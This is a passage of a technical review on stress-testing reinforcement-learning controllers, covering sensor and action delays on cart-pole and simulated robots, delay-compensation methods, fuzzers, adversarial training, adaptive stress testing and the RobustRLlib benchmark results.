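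A sweep can also miss a sudden failure between two settings. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) proves this with an artificial decision problem in which a delay of d steps causes no loss and a delay of d + 1 steps causes a constant loss. Only one action earns a reward, and which one depends on the starting state. With a delay of d, the agent learns the starting state just in time. With a delay of d + 1, it has to guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. Cart-pole is less artificial, but it has a similar threshold between the fifth and sixth wrong push from rest. It makes sense to test every step of delay near the expected limit.

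### What the remedies gain on a pendulum

Lee and colleagues tested several remedies on the same pendulum, so their results are the most useful for comparing remedies. The pendulum, InvertedPendulum-v2 in the MuJoCo simulator, is also a pole on a cart, but the agent chooses a continuous force every 0.04 s. They drew each reading's delay at random, from one step up to a maximum of 5, 10 or 20 steps, and trained all agents with the delay present. The λτ values below use the maximum delay and the standard cart-pole's growth rate, so they are only a rough guide to this pendulum.

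| Agent | What the policy acts on | Up to 0.2 s (λτ 0.79) | Up to 0.4 s (λτ 1.59) | Up to 0.8 s (λτ 3.18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Latest usable reading | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| State Augmentation-MLP | Augmented state | 283 | 59 | 24 |
| DC/AC | Augmented state | 855 | 5 | 4 |
| Conservative-VDPO | Augmented state, copying a delay-free policy | 774 | 611 | 19 |
| Conservative-BPQL | Augmented state, with a simpler critic | 959 | 937 | 567 |
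| Delayed-SAC | Predicted current state | 964 | 948 | 934 |

Without delay, SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) scored 964, while a random policy scored 6. With delay and no method to compensate for it, SAC dropped the pole almost immediately. The comparison is a little unfair to SAC, because Lee and colleagues made the delayed agent do nothing whenever it had no new usable reading, which happens often with random delays. A policy that kept acting on its previous reading might have lasted longer.

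Four of the agents received the augmented state, which holds enough information to work out the current state. With delays of up to 0.2 s, their scores still ranged from 283 to 959, so having the information is clearly not enough. The training method determines whether the agent learns to use it.

Conservative-BPQL gains its advantage by simplifying the critic, the network that evaluates actions during training. Critic updates can be delayed until the late readings arrive, so the critic can evaluate each action using the state in which the agent actually took it. Only the policy has to use the augmented state. The critic's learning problem therefore stays as small as it would be without delay, instead of growing with every action added to the list.

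This agent also holds every reading until the reading reaches the maximum age. In the middle column, it therefore always acts on readings 0.4 s old. Although λτ is then above the PD limit of 1.41, the agent keeps 97 per cent of the delay-free score, which the theory of predictor feedback allows.

Conservative-VDPO first learns a policy without delay, then trains a second policy to copy its actions using only delayed information. Liotet also studied this kind of imitation. This approach needs a delay-free version of the system to learn from, which a simulator can provide but a real machine with a slow sensor can't. On the pendulum, Conservative-VDPO came third with a 0.4 s delay and failed with a 0.8 s delay.

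Delayed-SAC predicts the current state from a delayed reading. It learns a model of how one action changes the state in one step, then applies the model once for each step of delay, using the actions it has already taken. A policy then acts on the predicted state as if it were a fresh reading. Lee and colleagues describe conservative-BPQL as the best performer across all tasks, but on the pendulum Delayed-SAC scored slightly higher at the two shorter delays and far higher at 0.8 s.

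Delayed-SAC's score of 934 at that delay does not show that it is robust, because it trained and ran on the same pendulum and its model only had to fit one set of physics. At a λτ of 3.18, the linear theory guarantees even the best controller a tolerance of only about 4 per cent for errors in its model. A frozen copy of Delayed-SAC might well drop the pole if the motor became a little weaker.

Prediction also works less well on more complicated systems. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a plane, has a time step of 0.05 s, so the three maximum delays are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 s. At those delays, Delayed-SAC scored 4,569, 2,564 and 1,378, while conservative-BPQL scored 5,584, 4,810 and 3,727. SAC without delay scored 8,608. Lee and colleagues suggest that small errors in each predicted step add up.

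**Recurrent memory.** A recurrent network updates an internal summary at each step, so it doesn't need a fixed list of past actions. In principle, it can learn to keep whatever it needs to estimate the present. Alves Neto points out that this avoids choosing the history length by hand but makes training slower and less stable. Duan and colleagues also found recurrent policies harder to train than policies without memory on their partly observed tasks, though the recurrent policies could find better solutions.

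The evidence that memory alone solves the delay problem is weak. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) compared a recurrent policy that didn't know the length of the delay with one that used the augmented state and one that ignored the delay. The recurrent policy did no better than either. The original deltatau-audit policy also had a memory, but it lost 18 per cent of its score when the delay was a single step. Training on fresh readings does little to teach a network to keep track of its recent pushes.

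**Training on random delays.** A designer can also vary the timing during training so that the policy learns a compromise, as domain randomization does with physical constants. The retrained deltatau-audit policy is an example, though its developer varied the speed rather than the sensor delay. Without memory or access to past actions, such a policy still can't distinguish between the possible present states, so it can only learn a response that works tolerably for most of them, probably a more cautious one.

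This kind of training can also fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Missile Autopilot Design* (2020) describes an attempt to make a missile controller more tolerant of latency. Of four maximum latencies used in training, only the smallest, 5 ms, led to convergence within 2,500 episodes. The resulting agent tracked its target less accurately than the original and had a less stable control signal, both without latency and when tested with latencies of up to 40 ms. Most of the test latencies were well above the 5 ms training maximum, which may explain why the agent did not improve at those latencies, but not why it performed worse without latency.

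### Why delay tests need some randomness

MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, like that of Gymnasium's cart-pole, so an agent can calculate the present state exactly from an old reading and its actions since then. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026) argue that delay therefore has no effect in theory in such a simulator. Once the first reading arrives, the delay does not hurt a perfect predictor, but until then the agent has to act blindly, which can matter on a cart-pole that falls quickly.

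If a learned policy does badly in a deterministic cart-pole simulator under a known, constant delay, the cause is its learning or its memory, unless the pole fell before the first reading arrived. If it does well, it may have learned to predict a simulator that has no randomness. A real cart has a motor whose force varies slightly, a track with uneven friction, and the occasional knock.

When the pushes vary randomly, an agent can no longer fully compensate for a sensor delay by predicting the motion. Suppose each 10 N push on the standard cart-pole has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. An agent that predicts the growing part of the motion, θ + θ̇/λ, then makes an error with a standard deviation of about 0.6 degrees when its reading is 0.1 s old, 1.0 degrees at 0.2 s and 2.4 degrees at 0.4 s. Learning can't remove this error, because the agent can't know about disturbances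 that don't yet appear in its readings.

Wikman and colleagues added 5 per cent noise to the actions in their own tests for this reason. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, added much more, and their results on HalfCheetah show that methods can differ greatly in how well they cope. With delays of up to 0.5 s, they compared their own agent, DA-Dreamer, with DCAC (the method that Lee and colleagues call DC/AC) and with an earlier method they call Encoding:

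| Variance of the action noise | DCAC | Encoding | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,841 | 4,189 | 4,985 |
| 0.2 | 2,061 | 3,539 | 3,400 |
| 0.6 | 1,177 | 1,769 | 1,708 |
| 1.0 | 147 | 384 | 588 |

DA-Dreamer had a clear lead in the deterministic simulator, but the lead was gone at a variance of 0.2. At that variance, DCAC had lost nearly half its score, while Encoding had lost only about a sixth. The first row alone therefore gives little indication of how a method copes with disturbances.

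However, noise makes the task harder even with a perfect sensor, and the comparison has no delay-free scores at the same noise levels, so it can't show how much of each loss came from the delay. A tester can separate the two effects by running four conditions: neither noise nor delay, noise alone, delay alone, and both together. If the loss with both is larger than the sum of the separate losses, the delay is doing extra damage because the agent can no longer predict the current state.

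### Delays that differ from training

An agent trained with delay may face a different delay in use, so a frozen test is useful for it too. Prediction has an advantage when the delay changes. Derman, Dalal and Mannor trained their prediction agent, Delayed-Q, with an action delay of ten steps and tested it at delays from five to fifteen. The mismatch caused no extra loss, and the agent did better at the shorter delays. On the standard cart-pole, the training delay would be 0.2 s and the test delays would be 0.1 to 0.3 s (λτ from 0.40 to 1.19).

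Delayed-Q gets this result because neither of its networks depends on the length of the delay. It learns its model from single steps, and it learns action values from data that pairs each action with the state where it took effect. If the new delay is known at test time, the program only has to run the model for a different number of steps. A policy that takes a fixed list of ten past actions as input can't adjust in this way, because a longer delay needs a longer list.

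Karamzade and colleagues studied the same question with random delays. They trained agents with delays spread evenly from 0 to 20 steps, then tested them with delays of 0 to 10 steps, 10 to 20 steps, or close to 10. DA-Dreamer did much better when the delays became shorter and only slightly worse when they became longer. DCAC and a version of the agent that stacked all incoming readings improved little with shorter delays, and the stacking version did much worse with longer ones.

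DA-Dreamer keeps the time stamp of each reading and learns a model of the system. When a late reading arrives, the agent goes back to the last moment for which it has a complete record and works forward. At each step it corrects its estimate if it has a reading for that step, and otherwise relies on the model. On the standard cart-pole, much of this would be unnecessary, because the newest reading contains the full state at that moment, so older ones add nothing. The method is more useful with a camera or a position sensor, where the agent needs several readings to work out a velocity.

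The mix of delays in the tests was new, but every individual delay had occurred in training, and none was longer than 20 steps. The tests are therefore less demanding than the phrase "unseen delay distributions" suggests. The published comparison also averages six simulated tasks whose steps have different lengths. Twenty steps last 1 s for HalfCheetah but only 0.16 s for Hopper, the one-legged robot, so the average doesn't distinguish coping with a long delay from coping with a large number of steps. On the standard cart-pole, 20 steps would be 0.4 s, or a λτ of 1.59.

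Karamzade and colleagues also trained DA-Dreamer without delay and switched on its correction for late readings only at test time. With delays of up to ten steps, this version scored 2,642 on HalfCheetah, against 4,985 for the version trained with delay. Both versions scored about 350 on Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. Training without delay lowered the score on three of the six tasks. An engineer who can't retrain a policy may therefore recover some of the loss by adding a predictor, though it helps much more on some systems than on others.

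An agent that sends its commands over a wireless network can't know in advance how long each one will take to arrive. Wikman and colleagues therefore have the agent send a table of possible actions instead of a single one. A small program next to the motor measures how late the message is and picks the matching row. On a cart-pole, the first row might contain a push to the right for a message that arrives after 0.02 s, and the fifth a push to the left for one that takes 0.1 s. Each row also holds further actions in case the next message is late or lost.

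To fill in the table, the agent, ACDA, has to guess which of its earlier commands will have reached the motor by the time the new one arrives. It assumes that they all take as long to arrive as the one it is now sending, which works well when delays change slowly but poorly when they suddenly spike. ACDA then predicts a range of likely states for each possible arrival time and uses them to choose its actions.

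Wikman and colleagues tested five simulated robots with action noise, using artificial delays and delays recorded over Wi-Fi in a university library and an office. With the library recording, ACDA scored 8,369 on HalfCheetah, and the best of the other methods scored 4,159. Each score is the best from any evaluation during training, which favors agents whose performance fluctuates. The size of the gap also depends on how the other methods handled the delay, since three of the six, including the one that scored 4,159, always assumed the worst delay, even when messages usually arrived quickly.

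When Wikman and colleagues also let the constant-delay methods assume shorter delays, ACDA was still the best in 15 of the 25 combinations of robot and delay. In the other ten, a simpler method with a well-chosen fixed delay did better, even though the real delay was sometimes longer than it assumed. For a cart-pole whose sensor is nearly always 0.04 s late and rarely 0.2 s late, planning for 0.04 s might be better than holding every reading for 0.2 s. A tester can compare the two settings by replaying recorded delays and counting how often the pole falls during the rare slow readings.

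## Searching for failures with adversaries and fuzzers

Each factor added to a grid multiplies the number of episodes it takes. The example grid of pole lengths and delays has 45 conditions and takes 27,000 episodes. Adding pole mass, cart mass, motor force and sensor noise at five settings each would bring it to 28,125 conditions and about 17 million episodes. Even then, it could easily miss a failure that occurs only with an unusual combination of settings. If a policy fails only in a region covering a tenth of the range of each of six factors, a grid with five evenly spaced settings per factor has about a 0.4 per cent chance of testing a point in that region.

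Grid testing is infeasible when disturbances change during an episode. If a gust can push the cart left or right at each of 500 steps, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of pushes. The alternative is to search, using the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next.

### From random sampling to guided search

The simplest search draws every factor at random for each run. If a fraction p of the conditions cause failure, about 3/p runs give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, however many factors there are. If one condition in 10,000 causes failure, that means about 30,000 runs. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so a near miss does not guide the search towards a failure.

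*Fuzzing* uses near misses to find failures. The method comes from software testing, where testers feed a program many altered inputs until it crashes. For a trained policy, the input is a starting state or a set of environment settings. The fuzzer runs some initial cases, called seeds, and scores each by how close it came to failure. It then slightly changes a high-scoring case, runs the new version, and keeps it if it looks useful for further changes.

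In cart-pole, every surviving run earns 500 points, whether the pole leaned 1 degree or 11, so the return can't guide the search. The search can instead use the pole's largest lean and the cart's largest distance from the centre. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) proposes a method for testing nearly flawless policies. It places new cases far from those that passed, because failures tend to fill connected regions and the neighbours of a passed case will probably pass too. It also uses the locations of known failures to decide which cases to run first.

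*Black-box optimization* treats the score as a function of the settings and gives it to a standard optimizer, which needs only the simulator's output. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

When simulation is slow, a faster learned model can predict which settings are worth simulating. *DreamTest* (2026) describes such a model and two ways to overstate its success. Failures recorded during training may belong to an earlier version of the policy, and a search that starts from recorded failures may only repeat them. Rerunning each case with the final policy and counting only new failures corrects for both problems.

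### A small search over pole length and delay

Consider the simple rule that pushes according to the sign of θ + θ̇/λ, with a search free to choose a pole length from 0.5 to 2 m and a delay of up to 0.2 s. To keep the arithmetic short, the rule knows the new pole's growth rate λ, can reverse its push at any moment and has unlimited track. In the linear model, the pole then swings from side to side with a peak lean of

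53° × [ 1 − √(1 − (exp(λτ) − 1)²) ].

A fuzzer could begin with three random cases and then alter whichever had the largest lean:

| Run | Pole length | Delay | Peak lean | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0.04 s | 0.8° | Random |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 0.08 s | 2.6° | Random |
| 3 | 0.7 m | 0.06 s | 3.0° | Random |
| 4 | 0.7 m | 0.08 s | 6.0° | Run 3 with a longer delay |
| 5 | 0.6 m | 0.08 s | 7.3° | Run 4 with a shorter pole |
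| 6 | 0.6 m | 0.10 s | 13.7°, a failure | Run 5 with a longer delay |

The search works, but it wasn't needed here. Failures fill about a third of this range, so random sampling would find one after about three tries on average. Guidance is useful when failures are rare, provided it doesn't slow the search down too much.

### Five fuzzers against random testing

The largest comparison so far shows how strong random testing can be. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks, and repeated every experiment five times. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground; and CARLA, a driving simulator. The tested policies were already fairly reliable, failing on 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of random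 cases respectively.

A failure counted only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same case, which guards against impossible tasks in the same way as a reference controller. The table gives the average number of crashes and, for two of the tasks, the number of distinct groups into which the crash behaviour fell:

| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA crashes | BipedalWalker groups | CARLA groups |
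|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz, which mutates test cases with little extra computation, found the most crashes on every task. It found only 2 per cent more than random testing on MountainCar, where the search varied a single number, the car's starting position. It found 49 per cent more on BipedalWalker and 85 per cent more on CARLA, though its CARLA count varied by more than half between repeats.

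How fast each method runs test cases explains much of the ranking. QDFuzz looks for crashes with different behaviour. On BipedalWalker, 5.6 per cent of its cases caused a crash, compared with 1.8 per cent for random testing. But random testing found more crashes in total, because it ran 445,000 cases while QDFuzz ran 132,000. In CARLA each case took about 18 seconds, so random testing could gain less by running more cases.

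The low counts partly reflect how some fuzzers manage their seeds. CureFuzz, which favours unfamiliar situations, started with 1,000 seeds on BipedalWalker and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every repeat, probably because it dropped each seed after one crash. On the two simpler tasks, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz stopped early because they ran out of seeds.

MDPFuzz found more crashes in CARLA than G-Model, which generates cases with a diffusion model, but fewer kinds of crash. Its 291 crashes fell into two groups, while G-Model's 188 fell into about ten. Two may be the smallest number of groups the grouping method can return, so MDPFuzz's crashes could be even more alike than that suggests. The fuzzers also found crashes from almost entirely different seeds, which is a good reason to run more than one.

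Kang and colleagues then retrained the BipedalWalker policy on each method's crashes and searched again for another 12 hours. In the policy retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5 per cent fewer crashes than in the original, but MDPFuzz found 30.7 per cent more and random testing found 15.1 per cent more. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's small set of crashes reduced the number found by all six methods, by between 2 and 79.5 per cent.

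The results on the separate set of 1,000 random cases are also discouraging. The original policy failed 16 of them, and the retrained versions failed between 13 and 26. If the reported regression rates are shares of all 1,000 cases, each retrained version failed between 9 and 20 cases that the original had passed. Retraining seems to have fixed most of the old failures and introduced about as many new ones. A tester who repairs a policy this way should check it with a different search from the one that supplied the training cases.

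None of these searches varied the physics or the sensor delay, so their crash counts don't apply to a search for pole lengths that make the controller fail. Such a search would probably still benefit from fast runs, because a cart-pole episode takes very little compute to simulate.

### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

A fuzzer usually fixes the conditions before a run starts, while an adversary trained by reinforcement learning can react during the run. In an early example from 2019, Behzadan and Hsu used DQN to train an adversary that forces wrong pushes on cart-pole policies. At each step, the adversary receives the state and the policy's chosen push, then either leaves the push alone or forces the one with the lower estimated value. It loses 1 point for each push it forces, and when the episode ends, it earns the points that the policy failed to score.

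The targets were one policy each from DQN, PPO2 (a version of proximal policy optimization) and A2C (advantage actor-critic):

| Target | Training steps | Forced pushes per episode, no limit | Points lost, budget of five pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 100,000 | 6.95 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 1,000,000 | 7.72 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 500,000 | 8.71 | 224 |

The unlimited test is a poor measure of the policies, since no policy can resist while the adversary is choosing the policy's pushes. The test with a budget of five is more informative, because recovery is still possible after five wrong pushes from rest. However, the budget may not have been strict. The printed reward subtracts 5 points for each forced push beyond the budget but doesn't forbid it, and the adversary can gain up to about 490 points by ending the episode early.

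Behzadan and Hsu rank A2C as the most robust of the three algorithms and DQN as the least. But they used only one policy per algorithm and trained PPO2 ten times as much as DQN, so the ranking is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves. The study is mainly of historical interest, for its early method of measuring how much interference a policy can take.

An adversary can also take part in training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) alternate between training a policy against a fixed adversary that applies forces to the system and training the adversary against the fixed policy. The adversary loses whatever reward the policy earns. In their pole-on-a-cart task, the adversary pushes on the centre of the pole.

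The adversary learned to push a tilted pole further over when the cart was still. If the pole was vertical and the cart was moving fast, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay underneath and could run off the track. The best policies from adversarial and ordinary training both scored a perfect 1,000 in the nominal environment. When Pinto and colleagues changed the pole's mass, the adversarially trained policies performed better.

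The method treats errors in the physics as extra forces. This works well for a weak motor, because a 5 N motor has the same effect as a 10 N motor with a 5 N force opposing every push. It works less well for a late sensor. If a policy can only push 10 N left or 10 N right, a late reading can make it push the wrong way, which is an error of 20 N. An adversary allowed only 10 N on the cart could cancel every push, so training against forces weak enough for the policy to withstand can't cover the worst errors that a delay causes. Pinto and colleagues also warn that very strong adversaries make learning unstable and, at the extreme, make the task impossible.

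### From the worst failure to the likeliest

The main objection to all these searches is that they find failures that would never happen. In the pole-length example, a search for the largest error would end at the most extreme values allowed, a half-metre pole and a 0.2 s delay. An engineer who expects a one-metre pole and a 0.04 s delay learns almost nothing from that result.

One response is to bound the disturbance. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets its pendulum adversary change gravity and mass by at most a set fraction in either direction. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) limits the sideways force on a pole to 2.5 units in either direction for both adversarial methods it compares. A bound is easy to apply, but all disturbances within it count as equally plausible, so the search still tends to end at the limit.

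The other reply is to weight each disturbance by its probability. The Stanford AI Lab, in a post on black-box safety validation, describes a simple version for an optimiser: subtract a multiple of the disturbance's probability from the cost that the search is minimising. *Adaptive stress testing* builds the same idea into a learning adversary. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the disturbances x₀, x₁, … that solve

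maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · …  subject to the run ending in failure.

The adversary receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus if the run failed and otherwise a penalty that grows with how far the run was from failing. If the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, the adversary will first learn to cause failures and then look for more likely ones.

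*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies adaptive stress testing to a cart-pole controlled by a neural network. The adversary adds a small force to the cart at every step. If a run ends without a failure, the adversary loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the normalised distance from failure. In the paper, the log-probability term has a minus sign, which would reward unlikely forces, so implementers should use the sign in the 2018 paper.

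The weighting favours many small pushes over one large one. Suppose the natural sideways force at each step follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 N. Ten pushes of 2 N deliver the same total impulse as one push of 20 N and nine steps with no push, but they are about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as likely.

The same weighting gives a more useful result in the pole-length example. Suppose the length and delay are independent and normally distributed, the length with a mean of 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the delay with a mean of 0.04 s and a standard deviation of 0.02 s. The most likely failure is a 0.88 m pole with a delay of 0.116 s. It is about twice as likely as the most likely failure with a 1 m pole, about 100 times as likely as the failure in run 6, and nearly 10¹⁶ times as likely as the worst corner. The engineer learns that a slightly short pole and a moderately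 late sensor are dangerous together.

Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure can be more likely than the most likely one, so finding it puts an upper limit on the likelihood of each of the others. The total likelihood of failure can still be higher than that limit, because many unlikely failures can add up. In this example, roughly one draw in 30,000 would fail, so sampling from the same distribution would usually take tens of thousands of runs to find one failure.

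Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage on a much harder problem, testing the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Their search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. When the search found no near-collision in an encounter, they could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one.

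They also searched for cases where ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They found 28 in 27,000 simulated paths, and 39 when the two systems swapped roles. On a cart-pole, a tester could use a reference controller as the second system to steer the search away from tasks that neither controller can do.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that an adversary rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never cause a failure. A measure of distance from failure helps prevent this, but some systems lack an obvious one. For those systems, they used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for tasks with few useful rewards, and it found collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian without a distance measure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compares search algorithms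 and reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the tree search used on the aircraft system, and did so more efficiently.

The results also depend on the probabilities that the tester supplies. Lee and colleagues judged that some of their near-collisions, in which a pilot suddenly swerved towards another aircraft, were rarer than their model implied, because it left out the early warnings that pilots receive. Underestimating how likely a failure is would be more dangerous. A normal distribution gives very long sensor delays almost no probability, but measured delays on a busy computer can have a long tail. If one episode in a thousand had a delay of 0.13 s or more, failures in the pole-length example would be more than 20 times as common as calculated, and most would involve a pole of nearly standard length.

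## Evidence from larger benchmarks and robots

Trained cart-pole policies often fail under changes that a well-chosen controller could handle. Larger systems have more joints, push against the ground or objects, and often rely on cameras. Simulated legged robots are similarly fragile, sometimes more so. Robot arms also perform badly with delayed sensor readings, but for a different reason, since an arm can stop and wait without falling over.

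### What RobustRLlib tests

The broadest comparison is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026 with 17 robust learning algorithms, six ordinary ones and 273 test conditions. Two earlier suites partly overlap with it. RRLS (Zouitine and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on continuous-control tasks, mainly under changed physics. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty tasks in which a tester can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, at random or with an adversary. The adversary can be a large language model that receives the current state and reward and returns a false state.

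Gu and colleagues mention time delay as one reason observations can be wrong. But according to a comparison by Chen and colleagues, neither Robust-Gymnasium nor RRLS has reported latency tests, and each comes with results for only four robust algorithms. RobustRLlib adds tests of late observations and late actions, and it lets a tester run a much larger set of algorithms through one interface. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had already published delay tests in 2020.

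The 273 conditions fall into three sets:

| Test set | Conditions | What changes | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 220 | The physics in 212, the actions in 8 | 14 robust, 6 ordinary |
| Single sources of error | 44 | Mostly observations, actions, physics or timing, on the one-legged robot Hopper | 14 robust, 2 ordinary |
| Combined errors | 9 | Several sources, separately and together, on Hopper and on an arm that pushes an object | The strongest online and the strongest offline method |

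*Online* algorithms learn by interacting with an environment, while *offline* algorithms learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times and ran each policy for 20 episodes per condition, using the same random seed for every policy. They rescaled the returns so that a random policy usually scores 0 and an expert or another strong reference scores 100.

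The total of 273 overstates the variety, because a change counts twice if it is used to test both online and offline algorithms. Three simulated walking and running robots contribute the same 72 changes to each half of the main grid, so its 220 conditions contain only 148 different changes. The main grid has no delays, so RobustRLlib's evidence about delay comes from a handful of conditions on Hopper, the pushing arm and a few more advanced robots.

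### The lead of robust methods

In the main grid, the robust algorithms scored on average 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones at the mildest level of change and 5.1 points higher at the harshest. For the walking and running robots, the levels change gravity, body dimensions and actuator strength by 10 to 40 per cent above or below normal. The levels are less regular for other tasks. For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, the harshest level doubles the actuator strength, while the level below it cuts the strength to a tenth.

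Both groups scored lower as the changes grew, and the robust group lost 5.2 points more than the ordinary group. If the robust methods led because they tolerated change better, the gap should have widened. Their lead was largest under the mildest changes, so it may already exist in the nominal environment, which would mean those methods simply produced better policies. The gap may also have narrowed because scores near zero leave little room for differences. Reporting what share of its nominal score each policy keeps would help separate these explanations.

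The average also mixes methods that build on different algorithms. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, between each robust method and the ordinary algorithm it extends. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Where the method builds in robustness | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average ordinary algorithm | Methods with a matching base |
|---|---|---|---|
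| Learning rule, online | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 | 3 |
| Training environment, online | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 | 2 |
| Learning rule, offline | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 | 1 |
| Training data, offline | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 | 1 |
| Learned model of the dynamics, offline | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 | 3 |

The ten methods beat the base algorithm by about 4 points on average. The size of the gain depends a lot on the choice of baseline. The three methods in the last row beat the average ordinary algorithm by 9.8 points, but they are only 2.5 points better than the strong offline algorithm they all extend.

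Even the gain in the first row may be overstated, because some of it could come from extra training. Two of the row's three methods are versions of ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that falsifies its observations. These versions trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets because ATLA's developers had used them.

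DR-SAC, which adds domain randomization to Soft Actor-Critic, outperformed the other online methods when the physics changed on Hopper. Its training varied gravity, body dimensions and actuator strengths within 10 per cent of normal, but the Hopper tests include an actuator at 80 per cent strength and sudden pushes. The result is therefore better evidence of extrapolation than the cart-pole mass experiment of Haroon and colleagues.

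Chen and colleagues also conclude that the kind of change a method targets does not reliably predict where it does best. Their online results only partly support this. DR-SAC led under changed physics, which it targets, and also under late actions. ATLA-SA, a version of ATLA with a memory, led under false observations, which it targets, and also under disturbed actions. By the researchers' own classification, no algorithm in the library targets delays or disturbed actions, so the leader under those changes had to be a method that doesn't target them. The offline leaders varied more. Anyone choosing a method for a robot with a slow sensor has to test it with the delay rather than rely on the method's description.

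### Late actions on legged robots

The clearest delay result comes from the combined tests, where Chen and colleagues used ATLA-SA and the strongest offline method, RORL. Hopper acts every 8 ms, and in this test delaying each action by one or two steps (8 to 16 ms) lowered the score by about two-thirds.

A rough calculation suggests that a delay of 16 ms is well below the point at which Hopper becomes impossible to control. A body that balances like a pendulum with its mass 1 m above the ground has a growth rate of about 3.1 per second, so this delay gives a λτ of about 0.05, compared with 0.08 for a single step of delay on the standard cart-pole. The pendulum model omits the leg's joints and its contact with the ground, which both involve faster motions than the body's fall, so Hopper's real margin is smaller. Even so, the policies probably failed well before the task became impossible.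 Running a reference controller with the same delay would test this.

Changed physics hurt performance even more than delay did, but this ranking depends on the ranges the researchers chose. On Hopper, "dynamics" combined four changes: friction, mass, actuator strength and an occasional push of 119 N, whereas "latency" was a single change. On the pushing arm, link mass ranged from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and joint damping went up to 1,800 times normal. Some of those arms may be impossible for any policy to control. Moving the arm's goal by 25 cm lowered the score by about a quarter.

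All the changes together lowered scores more than any single change did, and both methods fell below half their nominal scores. On Hopper, the delay alone cut the score by more than half. The experiment therefore can't show whether late actions and changed physics make each other worse, as the exp(λτ) bound suggests they should. Milder settings that each lower the score by perhaps a tenth on their own would give a clearer answer.

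Chen and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, under a different protocol with three training runs and 128 episodes per condition. They delayed its actions by 20 to 80 ms and counted how often it stayed upright for 20 s. The two policies with the highest scores survived only about a quarter of these episodes.

That score averages five conditions outside the training ranges, such as a slippery floor and heavier limbs, and only one of the five is a delay. A policy can therefore rank near the top and still fall over when its actions arrive late. SPiDR-PPO, which penalizes risky actions more when differently randomized simulators give different predictions of what happens next, had the best survival rate under delay. Its success shows that the humanoid can often stay up despite these delays, so it serves as a reference controller here. For a body with its mass 0.7 m above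 the ground, an 80 ms delay gives a λτ of about 0.3, again well below the linear limits.

The reason SPiDR-PPO did better is less clear. Training with delayed actions gives a policy an obvious advantage, and the published settings are inconsistent about whether training included delays. One table gives training delays of 20 to 60 ms for the humanoid, but the settings for DR-PPO, the domain-randomized policy, list only noisy observations and occasional pushes. Ordinary PPO trained in the nominal environment. Training all five algorithms with the same delays would show how much the penalty itself contributes.

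In a second task, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both opened a drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes, with changes that included action delays of up to 67 ms. These equal scores are also misleading, because SPiDR-PPO kept the strain on the arm's joint limits within the allowed budget in 84 per cent of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

### Robot arms that act on old images

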